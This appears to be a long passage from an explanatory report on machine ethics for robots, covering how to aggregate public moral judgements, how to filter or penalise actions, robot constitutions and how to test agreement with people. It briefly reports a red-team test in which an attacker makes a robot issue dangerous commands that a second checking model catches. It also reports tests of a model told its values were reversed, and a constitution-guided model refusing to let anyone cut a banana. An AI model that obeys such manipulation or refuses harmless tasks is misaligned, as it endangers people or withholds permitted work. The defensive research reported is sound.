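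The dilemmas may also have been easy. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports that when researchers pick Moral Machine outcomes at random, preferences are usually very similar across countries. If nearly everyone agrees, almost any way of combining their votes will give the same answer.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined cases on which people do disagree. They imagined a population made up of a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights. One can picture each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle θ between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree, and the average of the two arrows lies closer to the majority's. If the minority's share of the population is α, the average makes an angle φ with the majority's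 arrow, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

and the minority gets its way in φ/θ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority therefore has the least influence when it disagrees most. The percentages are only illustrative, because real groups are not uniform and real dilemmas may not vary evenly in every direction, as they do in the model. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem remains even when members of a group differ from one another.

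They also found that people could gain by misreporting their views. Whenever both groups settle on a best strategy, the majority wins every dispute. Patients filling in a form are unlikely to coordinate like this, but a manufacturer or a campaign group might. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers more extensive manipulation, in which people could try to change society's values, or even its membership, before anyone measures those values.

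A robot could instead pick a respondent at random for each decision and follow that person's view. A minority of 30% then wins 30% of disputes, and nobody gains by lying about their view. But a robot nurse that worked this way would give one patient the dose and refuse it to the next for no reason that either could accept. It would also occasionally follow a view that almost everyone finds appalling. Rules for a series of decisions can instead give each group its share of decisions over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* compares such rules with a single model trained on everyone's answers, and finds signs that the single model leans towards majority opinion.

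Taking turns between opposing views seems fair when a care robot chooses the music for a shared lounge. It is harder to defend when 70% of people think an act seriously wrongs a patient, because following the majority on other days does nothing for the patient who suffers the act on the minority's turn.

### The dispute over social choice

Baum argues that designers who let society decide still have to make moral choices. They have to decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. If a driverless car learned how fast to go from its passengers, other people harmed by its pollution would have no say. An environmentalist who drives fast would count in favour of speed if the car observed her driving, but against it if the car asked her opinion. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a persistent minority taught it obscenities.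 Giving each person one vote might have prevented that, but it can lead to a tyranny of the majority.

Baum adds that designers cannot leave these questions to the process, because they have to answer them to set it up. Similarly, women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concedes only that social choice may reduce how far designers impose their own views.

Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect that drawing on a wide range of people in a principled way will make AI systems fairer, improve the accuracy of feedback on questions of fact, and win broader acceptance. They ask the same questions as Baum about who takes part and how to combine the answers, but they argue that developers already combine people's views, often badly. Developers who train on human feedback usually assume that everyone's answers reflect one true set of preferences,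 plus noise, so they merge different moral views without choosing a rule for doing so. The same happens when they use a judgement model with a single set of weights. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of recent research, reports that formal conditions like Arrow's have helped researchers identify when alignment methods must fail in some respect.

Baum and Slavkovik, who side with Baum against Conitzer and colleagues, distinguish two tasks. Moral aggregation weighs the considerations in a case, such as pain against risk. Social aggregation combines different people's views. They argue that social aggregation moves the moral questions elsewhere, often hiding them, and cannot replace moral aggregation. Even a seemingly neutral rule, such as treating all voters alike, involves a moral choice. Sometimes identity ought to matter, as when people let someone choose first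 on their birthday, or when lived experience helps someone understand a case better. In the morphine example, the person in pain has a better claim to be heard than a patient down the corridor.

This argument shows that no method of combining views is morally neutral, but it doesn't show that choosing a method is as large an imposition as choosing the verdict. If 95% of respondents call an act wrong, any sensible rule will forbid it, whatever the rule's designers think. Their choice of rule matters mainly in close or divided cases. They can find these cases by running several rules on the same data, and they can publish where the results differ. Conitzer and colleagues have shown that social choice theory clarifies the options and exposes naive mistakes, but not which properties a rule for moral judgements should have. The theory cannot establish that by itself.

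### Protecting minorities

One advantage of majority rule is that it counts everyone's vote equally. It can also be accurate. If 101 people are each right about a case 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But people tend to share some errors, such as prejudice against a minority. If such a prejudice makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

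A supermajority rule gives large minorities a veto. For example, the robot could avoid any act that at least 25% of respondents call wrong. When the robot has a harmless alternative, this rule sacrifices little and spares many people from living with a machine whose conduct they condemn. But if every option causes harm, the veto may rule them all out. In Chen and Xie's mine train survey, most participants wanted the robot to redirect the train, but 28.9% called that impermissible. Many in the majority presumably thought it wrong not to redirect it, so a 25% veto could exclude both options.

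A veto can also help intolerant people control others. Suppose 30% of patients think it wrong for the robot to carry messages between two men who are a couple. The veto would stop the robot, even though the messages are nobody else's business. Baum and Slavkovik discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some matters should be up to the individual concerned. In their example, someone who objects to nudity can have a phone block such images, regardless of how other users would vote. Sen proved that no rule can always satisfy this condition along with certain other attractive ones, but the condition is still a good reason to ask who should decide a matter before counting votes.

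Local standards deal with disagreement between places. Fisher, List and colleagues warn in *Engineering Moral Machines* that a manufacturer who builds in one moral code may impose one culture's morality on another, and responses to the Moral Machine differed between countries in this way. Local standards also suit the argument from legitimacy, since the people who live with a robot set its rules. However, the outcome can depend on where the boundaries are drawn. Suppose a hospital's three wards vote 28 to 2, 11 to 19 and 11 to 19 on whether a robot may wake patients for visitors (invented figures). The hospital as a whole votes 50 to 40 in favour, but two of its three wards vote against. Letting each ward decide for itself would satisfy 66 of the 90 patients, compared with 50 under a single rule.

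Letting each ward set its own rule works for waking patients, but it would not be acceptable for a ward to vote to have the robot serve one religion last, because a local majority can mistreat a minority as easily as a national one can. Turiel's question about authority offers a rough way to tell the two kinds of rule apart, since a rule can vary from ward to ward if people think it depends on local custom.

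A set of rights that no vote can remove protects people whom the other arrangements fail. It would have blocked the vote that disenfranchised black men in Pennsylvania. Noothigattu and colleagues' design could include such rights, because it applies legal constraints before the vote. They also hope to add ethical principles over time, with society's choice as a fallback. But somebody has to write the list of rights. Rights can also conflict, as when protecting one patient's privacy would put another at risk, and a long list would leave little for ordinary people to decide.

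A short list of minimum protections, based on rights the law already recognises, therefore seems the best place to start. People can then decide matters that mainly concern themselves, and the robot can avoid actions that a large minority condemns if it has another acceptable option. Majority judgement can settle most of what remains, with local majorities deciding where customs vary. The robot nurse would then not give a dose the patient had refused, however many people on the ward favoured it.

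## Putting the predicted judgements into the robot's choice of action

With a judgement model and a rule for combining verdicts, a robot can score each action it considers, for example "15% of people would call this wrong". Its designers still have to decide how much weight to give that score against the action's usefulness. The score also depends on how the robot describes the case to the model, so a moral error can occur before the robot predicts anyone's judgement.

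### The robot's decision cycle

Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, divide a robot's processing into five stages: obtaining information, analysing it, generating alternative actions, selecting one and performing it. They consider generating and selecting the key stages for ethics. A robot that follows ordinary people's judgements also has to predict what each action would lead to and how people would judge that action. Its cycle therefore has six steps if obtaining and analysing information are counted as one.

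| Step | What the robot nurse does | A possible moral error |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Registers the request, the pain and the last dose | Misses the painkillers a visitor has brought |
| List options | Considers giving the dose, refusing it or calling the doctor again | Leaves out calling a doctor on another ward |
| Predict outcomes | Estimates the relief and risk from each option | Underestimates how long the doctor will take |
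| Predict judgements | Estimates how many people would call each option wrong | Applies verdicts about a healthy adult to a frail one |
| Choose | Weighs those shares against usefulness | Gives the task too much weight |
| Act | Carries out the option | Gives the dose to the wrong patient |

If each step goes right 95% of the time and errors are independent, at least one step will go wrong in about 26% of decisions. Many of these errors will be harmless, but those in the first two steps are especially hard to correct later. If the robot misses the painkillers, even a perfect judgement model will predict people's verdict on the wrong case. If the other ward's doctor is not on the list of options, the robot cannot choose to call them, however well it ranks the rest. Designers need to ask people what else the robot could have done, as well as check whether it picked the best option on its list,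 because the second check won't reveal missing options.

Perception is a serious weak point. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models recognise a risk of injury. The models were less accurate on videos than on written scenarios, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A judgement model that does well on written survey cases may therefore do much worse on input from a robot's camera.

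One way to predict outcomes is to put a simulator inside the robot. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, describes a robot with a "consequence engine". The robot simulates each action it could take next and evaluates the consequences. Hard-coded rules then select the action that minimises harm. The article does not report how often the robot chose well.

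Winfield considers this robot an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. He also calls it an "ethical zombie", because its rules compel it to act as it does and it cannot justify its choices afterwards. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, a philosopher who read his team's paper, told him that the robot could take into account one kind of moral consideration, consequences, but that this did not mean it could choose the right action all things considered.

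A robot that follows ordinary people's judgements could keep the simulator and replace the harm rules with a judgement model. The model would receive a description of the action's likely result as well as its name, because people may see nothing wrong with "drive through the relatives' room" until they learn that a family is grieving there. People could also object to an action for reasons other than harm, such as a broken promise.

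### Filter, penalty or training reward

A robot can use the predicted share of people who would call an action wrong in three ways.

- **Filter:** the robot discards every option whose share is above a set limit, then takes the most useful of the rest.
- **Penalty:** the robot scores each option as V − k × w and takes the highest score. V is the option's value for the task, w is the share of people who would call it wrong, and k determines how heavily their judgement counts.
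- **Training reward:** while the robot is learning, a program lowers its reward whenever it does something people would judge wrong. The robot gradually learns to avoid such actions, and may not need to check each one once it is in use.

Suppose a hospital robot is carrying clean bedding to a ward (all the figures are invented). It can cut through a room where a patient is asleep (A), go through the relatives' room, which looks empty (B), or ask a nurse which way to go and wait for an answer (C).

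| Option | Task value | Share who judge it wrong | 20% filter | Penalty of 5 × share | Penalty of 20 × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient's room | 10 | 45% | removed | 7.75 | 1.0 |
| B: relatives' room | 7 | 15% | 7 | 6.25 | 4.0 |
| C: ask a nurse | 4 | 2% | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The filter and the heavier penalty both select B, while the lighter penalty selects A. The robot will take A if k is below 10, B if k is between 10 and about 23, and C if k is higher. An ordinary survey cannot determine k, because respondents say whether an act is wrong, not how much delay they would accept to avoid it. Designers could also ask about acceptable delay, for instance how late the bedding may arrive if the alternative is to risk waking a patient.

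With a penalty, a sufficiently useful act can outweigh almost any objection. If the ward urgently needed the bedding and A's value rose to 30, the robot would take A under the heavier penalty even if 95% of people called it wrong, because A would still score 30 − 19 = 11. Scheutz's example of the wounded person involves a similar fault, because the robot lets the energy it would use outweigh a duty to help.

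A filter prevents this but ignores differences below its limit. The robot would choose an option worth 7.1 that 19% of people condemn over one worth 7 that hardly anyone minds. A reasonable compromise is to filter out options that a large share of people condemn and apply a penalty to the rest. Both methods count how many people object but ignore how strongly, so designers who have severity ratings should use them too.

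### Testing the three methods in text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of all three methods in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command. The games often reward bad behaviour, and in walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

A team of students spent six months marking the morally relevant events in the games' source code. They graded each event from 1 to 3; theft, for example, is a 2 and murder a 3. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the grades for the harm it does to others in one episode of play.

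The agent used a language model to propose commands, and learned from experience how many points each was likely to bring. The researchers added a classifier trained on the commonsense part of the ETHICS dataset, which gave every command an immorality score. In the filter version, the agent ranked commands by:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here Q is the long-run reward the agent expects from action *a* in context *c*, f(*a*) is the classifier's score, and τ is the limit. The term in square brackets is 1 if the score exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the penalty, γ, at 10, which was large enough to amount to a ban. In the penalty version they subtracted γ · f(*a*), so each command was penalised in proportion to its score. For the training reward, they deducted 0.5 for each immoral action.

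| Method | Immorality score | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral check | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Training reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Training reward with the students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Filter with the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The filter reduced the immorality score by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text also gives a figure of 64%, which does not match its tables. The penalty did worst, probably because the classifier was unreliable. It answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly, so small differences between its scores meant little. A fixed limit ignored most of those differences. A penalty might do better with a model that predicts accurate percentages.

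Better moral information made more difference than the choice of method. When the students' own labels replaced the classifier, the filter's score fell from 1.90 to 0.13. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.13 to situations the agent could not avoid. These may include moments when the language model generated no acceptable command, another case of the missing option problem.

The training reward's one advantage is that it can take an action's consequences into account. The classifier saw only the command, and "I press the button" looks harmless whatever the button does. But an agent has to do something wrong before a lower reward can teach it not to. The filtered agent behaved less immorally than the unfiltered one at every stage of training. Designers who want to use a training reward for a hospital robot should do the early training in simulation.

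The researchers tried only one size of deduction for the training reward, and a larger one might have worked better. The agents completed less than 4% of the games. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality score of 14.12, apparently because some puzzles require wrongdoing, so a strict filter might block an agent that got further. The students' labels drew on several moral theories rather than a survey of the public, so the experiment is evidence about ways of using a moral signal, not about how well an agent can follow ordinary people's judgements.

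### If the robot may have misread the scene

So far, the bedding robot has treated the relatives' room as empty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has failed to detect a family who have just had bad news, and that in this case 90% of people would judge it wrong to drive through. The expected share for B is now:

0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 90% = 22.5%

This is above the 20% limit, so the filter leaves only C. Under the heavier penalty, the robot now chooses C too, because B's score falls from 4.0 to 2.5. Even a small chance of a misreading can change the robot's choice. The filter rules out B once that chance passes about 6.7%, and under the heavier penalty C overtakes B at about 2.7%.

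The figure of 22.5% is a weighted average over two possible situations. If the room is empty, 15% of people will object, and if it is occupied, 90% will. Another act might get the same figure because 22.5% of people would object whatever the situation, with no risk that nearly everyone will condemn it. Designers who care about this difference could add a second limit, such as removing any option with more than a 5% chance that most people would condemn it.

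The robot could also look into the room again before choosing. Suppose a second look always reveals whether anyone is there. Under the heavier penalty, the robot would find the room empty 90% of the time and take B, for a score of 4.0. Otherwise it would ask the nurse, for 3.6. The average score is 3.96, compared with 3.6 for asking straight away, so a second look is worthwhile if the delay lowers the score by less than 0.36 points. If each minute of delay lowers it by one point, the look can take about 20 seconds. The robot can do this only if its designers included "look again" among its options.

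### When to ask a person

Asking a person makes most sense when the answer could change what the robot does and waiting would do little harm. The answer could well change the robot's action when a small error in the prediction would do so, or when the case is unlike any that people have judged. The robot should also ask when respondents have said a person ought to make this kind of decision.

A longer wait can reverse the choice. C had a value of 4 because a three-minute wait, at one point per minute, took 3 points off the delivery's value of 7. If all the nurses are busy and the wait is ten minutes, C's value falls to −3. After the possible misreading, the filter would still select C because it is the only option left. Under the heavier penalty, the robot would go through the relatives' room, since that option scores 2.5 and C scores −3.4.

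People's moral verdicts also depend on how long the delay is. Perhaps 2% would object if a patient waited three minutes for a pillowcase, but far more would if a patient in agony waited an hour for morphine. The model should therefore predict the verdict on "ask, and wait an hour", and the robot should repeat the prediction as time passes.

In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) discuss the view that machines should not act autonomously when there is no consensus on the most ethical action. Like Scheutz, they reply that doing nothing is also a moral choice. They add that keeping machines idle gives up benefits such as fewer road accidents with self-driving cars.

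This reply applies to deferral only when nobody takes over. If a doctor answers the robot nurse's call, the doctor decides, but if nobody answers, the robot has in effect withheld the morphine. Every request for help therefore needs a deadline and a plan for what the robot will do if nobody has answered by then.

Deferral also takes up staff time. In an invented example, a robot that makes 200 morally relevant decisions in a shift and defers on a tenth of them, at two minutes each, will take up 40 minutes. Nurses who get too many requests may start to approve them without looking, so that the robot is in effect making decisions that are recorded as the nurse's.

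### When no option is acceptable

Suppose the doctor's line is dead, and the model predicts that 45% of people would call it wrong to give the morphine, 60% to refuse it and 35% to keep trying other doctors (invented figures). A filter with a 20% limit removes all three options. The penalty method always produces a choice but doesn't show when that choice is a bad one, so the robot should separately record that every option was above the limit.

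The simplest fallback is to take the option that the fewest people condemn, which here is to keep calling. But the 35% who condemn that option might think it cruel, while the 45% who condemn giving the dose might think it only slightly improper. It also matters that the robot can still give the dose after ten minutes of calls but cannot take back a dose it has given. This favours continuing to call for a while, though the patient's pain during those minutes cannot be undone either.

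The designers should choose the fallback before the robot enters service and include it in their survey. After using the fallback, the robot should report the case to a person, who can help the patient, investigate why every option was bad and add the case to the next round of questions.

### Robot constitutions

One recent approach screens a robot's actions against rules written in ordinary language. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave a model that handles text and images a "constitution", a list of rules placed at the start of its prompt. They then showed the model a scene and a proposed instruction, and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. This works like a filter that uses written rules instead of a numerical limit on objections.

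The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, generated most of the constitutions automatically.

1. They took an ordinary picture from a robot's camera and had a model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table.
2. An image generator made the change.
3. The model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and a rule against the bad ones. One such rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
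4. A program merged thousands of such rules into a shorter list and left out overlaps and conflicts.
5. For some constitutions, a model then looked for a situation in which each rule would fail and amended the rule to deal with it. For example, Asimov's law against injuring a human would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amendment told the robot to minimise harm.

The researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test the constitutions. Its evaluation questions have 1,140 labels from people who voted on whether instructions were undesirable. To imitate a model that somebody has tampered with, the researchers repeated the test after telling the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still obey its constitution.

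| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| "Most Humans", two lines | 77 | 85.0% | 66.8% |
| The same, amended once | 388 | 88.3% | 61.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

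The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. In normal conditions, the longest constitution raised agreement by only about four points, from 83.6% to 87.7%. Part of that gain may come from the question, because a model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider more ambiguous. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the best one may lead partly by luck. The improvement with reversed values is much larger and suggests that detailed rules are most useful as protection against a faulty or compromised model.

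The "Most Humans" constitution is probably the closest to lay judgement, as its name suggests that it refers the model to what most people would think. After one amendment, it did slightly better than the longest constitution in normal conditions. Because the text is so short, the model must rely on what it has already learned about people's views, so the model is in effect a general-purpose judgement model.

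Written rules are useful because people can read and change them. The model can also cite the rule behind a refusal, and Alaieri and Vellino argue that people need such explanations before they can trust a robot's decisions. But rules need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let anyone cut a banana because one rule protected fragile items. It also refused to allow cutting an egg because of a rule against harming living things. The researchers consider the banana refusal a failure, but say people disagree about whether cutting the egg is wrong. A robot that follows the majority would presumably cut the egg, while one in a vegan household might not.

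Several of the generated rules concern deferring to humans. One of them requires the robot to seek guidance from human supervisors in unfamiliar situations, which it can do only if it recognises that a situation is unfamiliar.

Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They did not build this system, but they tested the idea of a second check on seven driving scenarios in which an attacker had already made a robot's main model issue a dangerous command. A second model with no constitution caught five of the seven commands. It caught all seven when its instructions also told it to reason step by step and warned it about trickery. Seven cases are too few to establish how reliable such a check would be.

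The benchmark also measures undesirability, which is broader than wrongness. One of its undesirable instructions is to forget the guard on a vegetable slicer, which most people would call careless rather than immoral. Designers who want a robot to follow moral judgements could use the same method but would have to ask people a different question.

### Noticing danger in time

Jindal and colleagues built the successor, ASIMOV-2.0, to test whether models can identify physical danger and when to intervene. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, most based on hospital records of injuries or on industrial safety standards. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her immediately. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then predict how much the robot's action would reduce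 the risk.

On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Models did worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the injury that could still follow. This weakness matters for a moral algorithm because people's verdict on telling the grandmother depends on what telling her would achieve.

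In the image test, a model received a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A robot that misjudges its own body may list options it cannot safely carry out. In the video test, the models had to name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of people's answer in 56% of the videos. These were leading models in September 2025, and newer ones may do better.

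The researchers also trained a robotics model on 200 examples of such limits, lowering its reward whenever it pointed to a forbidden object. It then broke the limits less often than any of the major models they tested, with no significant loss of accuracy in pointing. This suggests that a small amount of well-chosen training can teach a model to respect explicit limits. Disputed moral verdicts may be harder to teach, and ASIMOV-2.0 leaves out cases on which its raters disagreed.

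Benchmarks such as *EmbodiSafety* (2026) have continued research on physical risk by testing how well embodied AI systems understand and respond to it. But a robot could pass every test of physical safety and still violate a patient's privacy, for example by reading their letters aloud.

Moral checks also take time, so robots need faster protections too. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google's robot models, describes a system that reasons about safety before it acts but can also trigger low-level protections such as collision avoidance. With such protections, the bedding robot can stop for a child in the corridor without first predicting how people would judge its action.

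### Limits of computation

Even with perfect information, a robot may not have time to work out the best thing to do. Choosing a single action is easy if the robot knows how good each outcome would be, because it only has to check each action once. But most tasks take several actions, and these affect one another. Closing a patient's door and dimming the lights may each be harmless, but doing both could frighten a confused patient. The robot therefore has to assess whole plans, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of actions.

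| Possible actions | Combinations | Combinations where order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 7 | 127 | 13,699 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |

The middle column is 2ⁿ − 1, where *n* is the number of possible actions and no action occurs twice in a plan. If the robot took a thousandth of a second to assess each plan, checking every ordered plan for ten possible actions would take nearly two and three-quarter hours.

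Predicting outcomes can be just as difficult. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that even approximating these probabilities is NP-hard in general.

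These results describe the worst case, so a robot may still be able to compute some moral decisions. A robot with four possible actions can check all 64 ordered plans almost instantly. Engineers can make larger problems manageable by considering only short plans or by using a simple network, such as a single chain of causes. However, a simple network may leave out a cause that matters. Some approximations are fast only if no probability is close to zero, which is a problem in a hospital, where the worst accidents are rare.

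An approximate method is also not guaranteed to find the best plan. Some methods guarantee a score within a certain distance of the best, but plans with similar scores can be very different morally. A plan that scores 98% as well as the best one might include an act that most people condemn, if its other benefits make up for the penalty.

A filter that removes three of ten actions before the robot starts to combine them cuts the number of ordered plans from nearly ten million to 13,699. However, the filter has to judge each action by itself. Opening a patient's locker may look wrong on its own but be fine if the patient has asked for the glasses inside. If the robot discards that action at the start, it will never find the acceptable plan.

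Designers can do some of the computation in advance, as when they train a robot with a reward. They can also use a smaller model, but Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models were generally worse at recognising danger. Giving these models more time to reason reduced their errors, but this offsets some of the time saved. Long constitutions also slow the model, because it has to process nearly 300,000 characters of rules with each request.

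A robot on a ward therefore needs a time limit for each kind of decision. When the limit passes, it can carry out the best acceptable plan it has found so far, or a default that its designers have already checked against people's judgements. The bedding robot's default can be to stop and wait. Fox's bus would go over the bluff if it waited, so its designers must choose a different default before it leaves the depot.

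## Testing whether the robot follows people's judgements

Suppose a hospital logs 10,000 of its robot's decisions, of which only 200 are nontrivial (all the figures are invented). In the other 9,800, such as whether to recharge before or after a delivery, people would accept whatever the robot normally does. A robot that ignores morality gets all 9,800 right and, by luck, half of the 200. It agrees with people in 99% of all cases, but in only 50% of the cases for which it needs a moral algorithm.

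The overall score is a weighted average:

overall = (1 − s) × T + s × N

Here s is the share of decisions that are nontrivial, T is the score on the trivial ones and N is the score on the nontrivial ones. With s at 0.02, raising N from 50% to 100% raises the overall score by only one point. The overall score can also rank two robots in the wrong order. Suppose a second robot gets 90% of the nontrivial decisions right but has a faulty sensor, which makes it block a doorway in 1.5% of the trivial ones. It scores 98.3% overall, so a hospital that compared overall scores would buy the first robot, which ignores morality.

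Testers should therefore report the nontrivial cases separately. They also have to search the log for them, because a random sample of 500 decisions would contain only about ten. Whoever picks the cases should not know what the robot did in them, or they may leave out its failures without meaning to. Even with all 200 cases, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

### One more person as the yardstick

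People disagree about many nontrivial cases, so the robot's score on them means little without a human score for comparison. If 70% of people call an act wrong, a person picked at random will match the majority only 70% of the time. A tester can measure human agreement by comparing each respondent's verdict on each case with the majority verdict of the other respondents, then averaging the results. If people average 80% and the robot gets 78%, it does about as well as a typical respondent.

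In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected most of the data for such a comparison. They chose 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, most of them about everyday life, and had three people from a pool of five judge each one afresh. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.3–88.9% of items. Pairs of these people agreed 88.1% of the time.

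These figures are not directly comparable, even though they look equal, because a majority of three is easier to match than a single person. One person's odd verdict usually gets outvoted. The published agreement rate implies that a fourth person from the same pool would match the majority between 88.1% and 92.6% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreement comes from a few evenly split items, and the higher one if it is spread evenly over all items. The three models are therefore at the lower end of this range.

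Machidon and colleagues also report kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three models agree with the human majority about as closely as the people agree with one another, if both κ values are calculated with the same level of chance agreement. The original values are 0.849–0.857 for the models and 0.755 for the people, but they appear to assume different levels. Working backwards gives chance agreement of about 22% for the models and 51% for the people, although every question had two possible verdicts. Using 51% for both lowers the models' κ to about 0.76–0.77.

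Agreement also varied by topic, which the average doesn't show. The three models matched the majority on 91–94% of the commonsense items but only 82–88% of those about justice. All five people had a broadly Central European background, so the models might agree more or less often with people from elsewhere.

### Larger models and the Moral Machine

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models come closer to human preferences. He gave 75 versions of language models up to 10,000 driverless car dilemmas each and estimated how strongly nine factors affected each model's choices. For age, this is the average change in the probability that the model spares a character when the character is young instead of old. He then compared the nine numbers with those for visitors to the Moral Machine website:

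D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's numbers and h₁ to h₉ are the visitors'. A distance D of zero would mean every factor influenced the model exactly as much as it influenced people on average.

The distance between models' and people's judgements fell roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to people's judgements, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). Models that reason at length before answering were closer than others of the same size, especially among the smaller models. After allowing for size, Takemoto found that newer models were no closer than older ones, but he had little chance of detecting a trend because 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025. He used estimates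 of size for GPT and Claude models because their developers do not publish it.

A smaller distance does not always mean a model agrees with the majority more often. Suppose 80% of people spare the larger group, whatever else varies. The factor for numbers is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that always spares the larger group agrees with the majority every time, but its factor is 1.0, which adds 0.4² to the sum under the square root. D therefore penalises a model for being more one-sided than the public, which is useful if the robot has to estimate how divided people are. D does not show whether a model gives too much weight to saving the most lives or treats jaywalkers differently from how the public would. And since the visitors chose between outcomes, even a distance of zero would not show that a model can identify which of its options people think are wrong.

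### Firm answers to divided questions

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this one-sidedness in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, using 14 pairs of kidney patients from an earlier survey of people. Each patient was described by age, drinking and number of dependants. They showed each model all 14 pairs 60 times. On average, the less popular patient in a pair received 17.3% of people's choices, but between 0.24% and 6.19% of a model's, depending on the model.

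This comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because it sets answers from many people who disagree with one another against repeated answers from a single model. A single person would also repeat most answers, although people do waver on close cases. The result is a problem mainly for designers who use a model's verdict in place of a survey, because the verdict doesn't show that a large minority of people would disagree.

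Models also rarely expressed indecision, even when Dickerson and colleagues let them choose a coin flip instead of a patient. Extra training on a small number of human decisions made the models match people's choices better and express indecision more often, but their pattern of indecision still did not fully match people's.

The models mostly agreed with people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first. But Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what people chose. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but no longer matched people's choices when age and drinking differed too. Varying one feature at a time would not have revealed this second mismatch. These models are now old, and newer ones may weigh the features differently.

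When a model predicts the percentage of people who would call an act wrong, instead of giving a single verdict, testers can compare its prediction with the survey figure. If 60% of people call an act wrong and the model predicts 100%, it matches the majority verdict but is off by 40 percentage points. An error that large can change what a robot does if it rules out acts that more than a fixed percentage of people would call wrong, or calls a nurse when opinion is divided.

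### The same verdict for different reasons

A model could match people's verdicts in a test and still fail on new cases if it relied on different features of the cases than people do. Machidon and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking both people and models to justify their verdicts. For each commonsense item they judged morally wrong, the people and models picked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of principles by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third.

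| Pairs compared | Average overlap, commonsense items |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.420 |
| A person and a model | 0.350 |
| Two leading models | 0.687 |

People and models gave somewhat different reasons. The leading models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% of mentions against 18.4%), and cited honesty and promises less often. The largest gap was in a set of items about excuses. In one, a driver says they don't have to pay a toll because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. The models were apparently reacting to the theft rather than judging whether it excuses a driver from paying.

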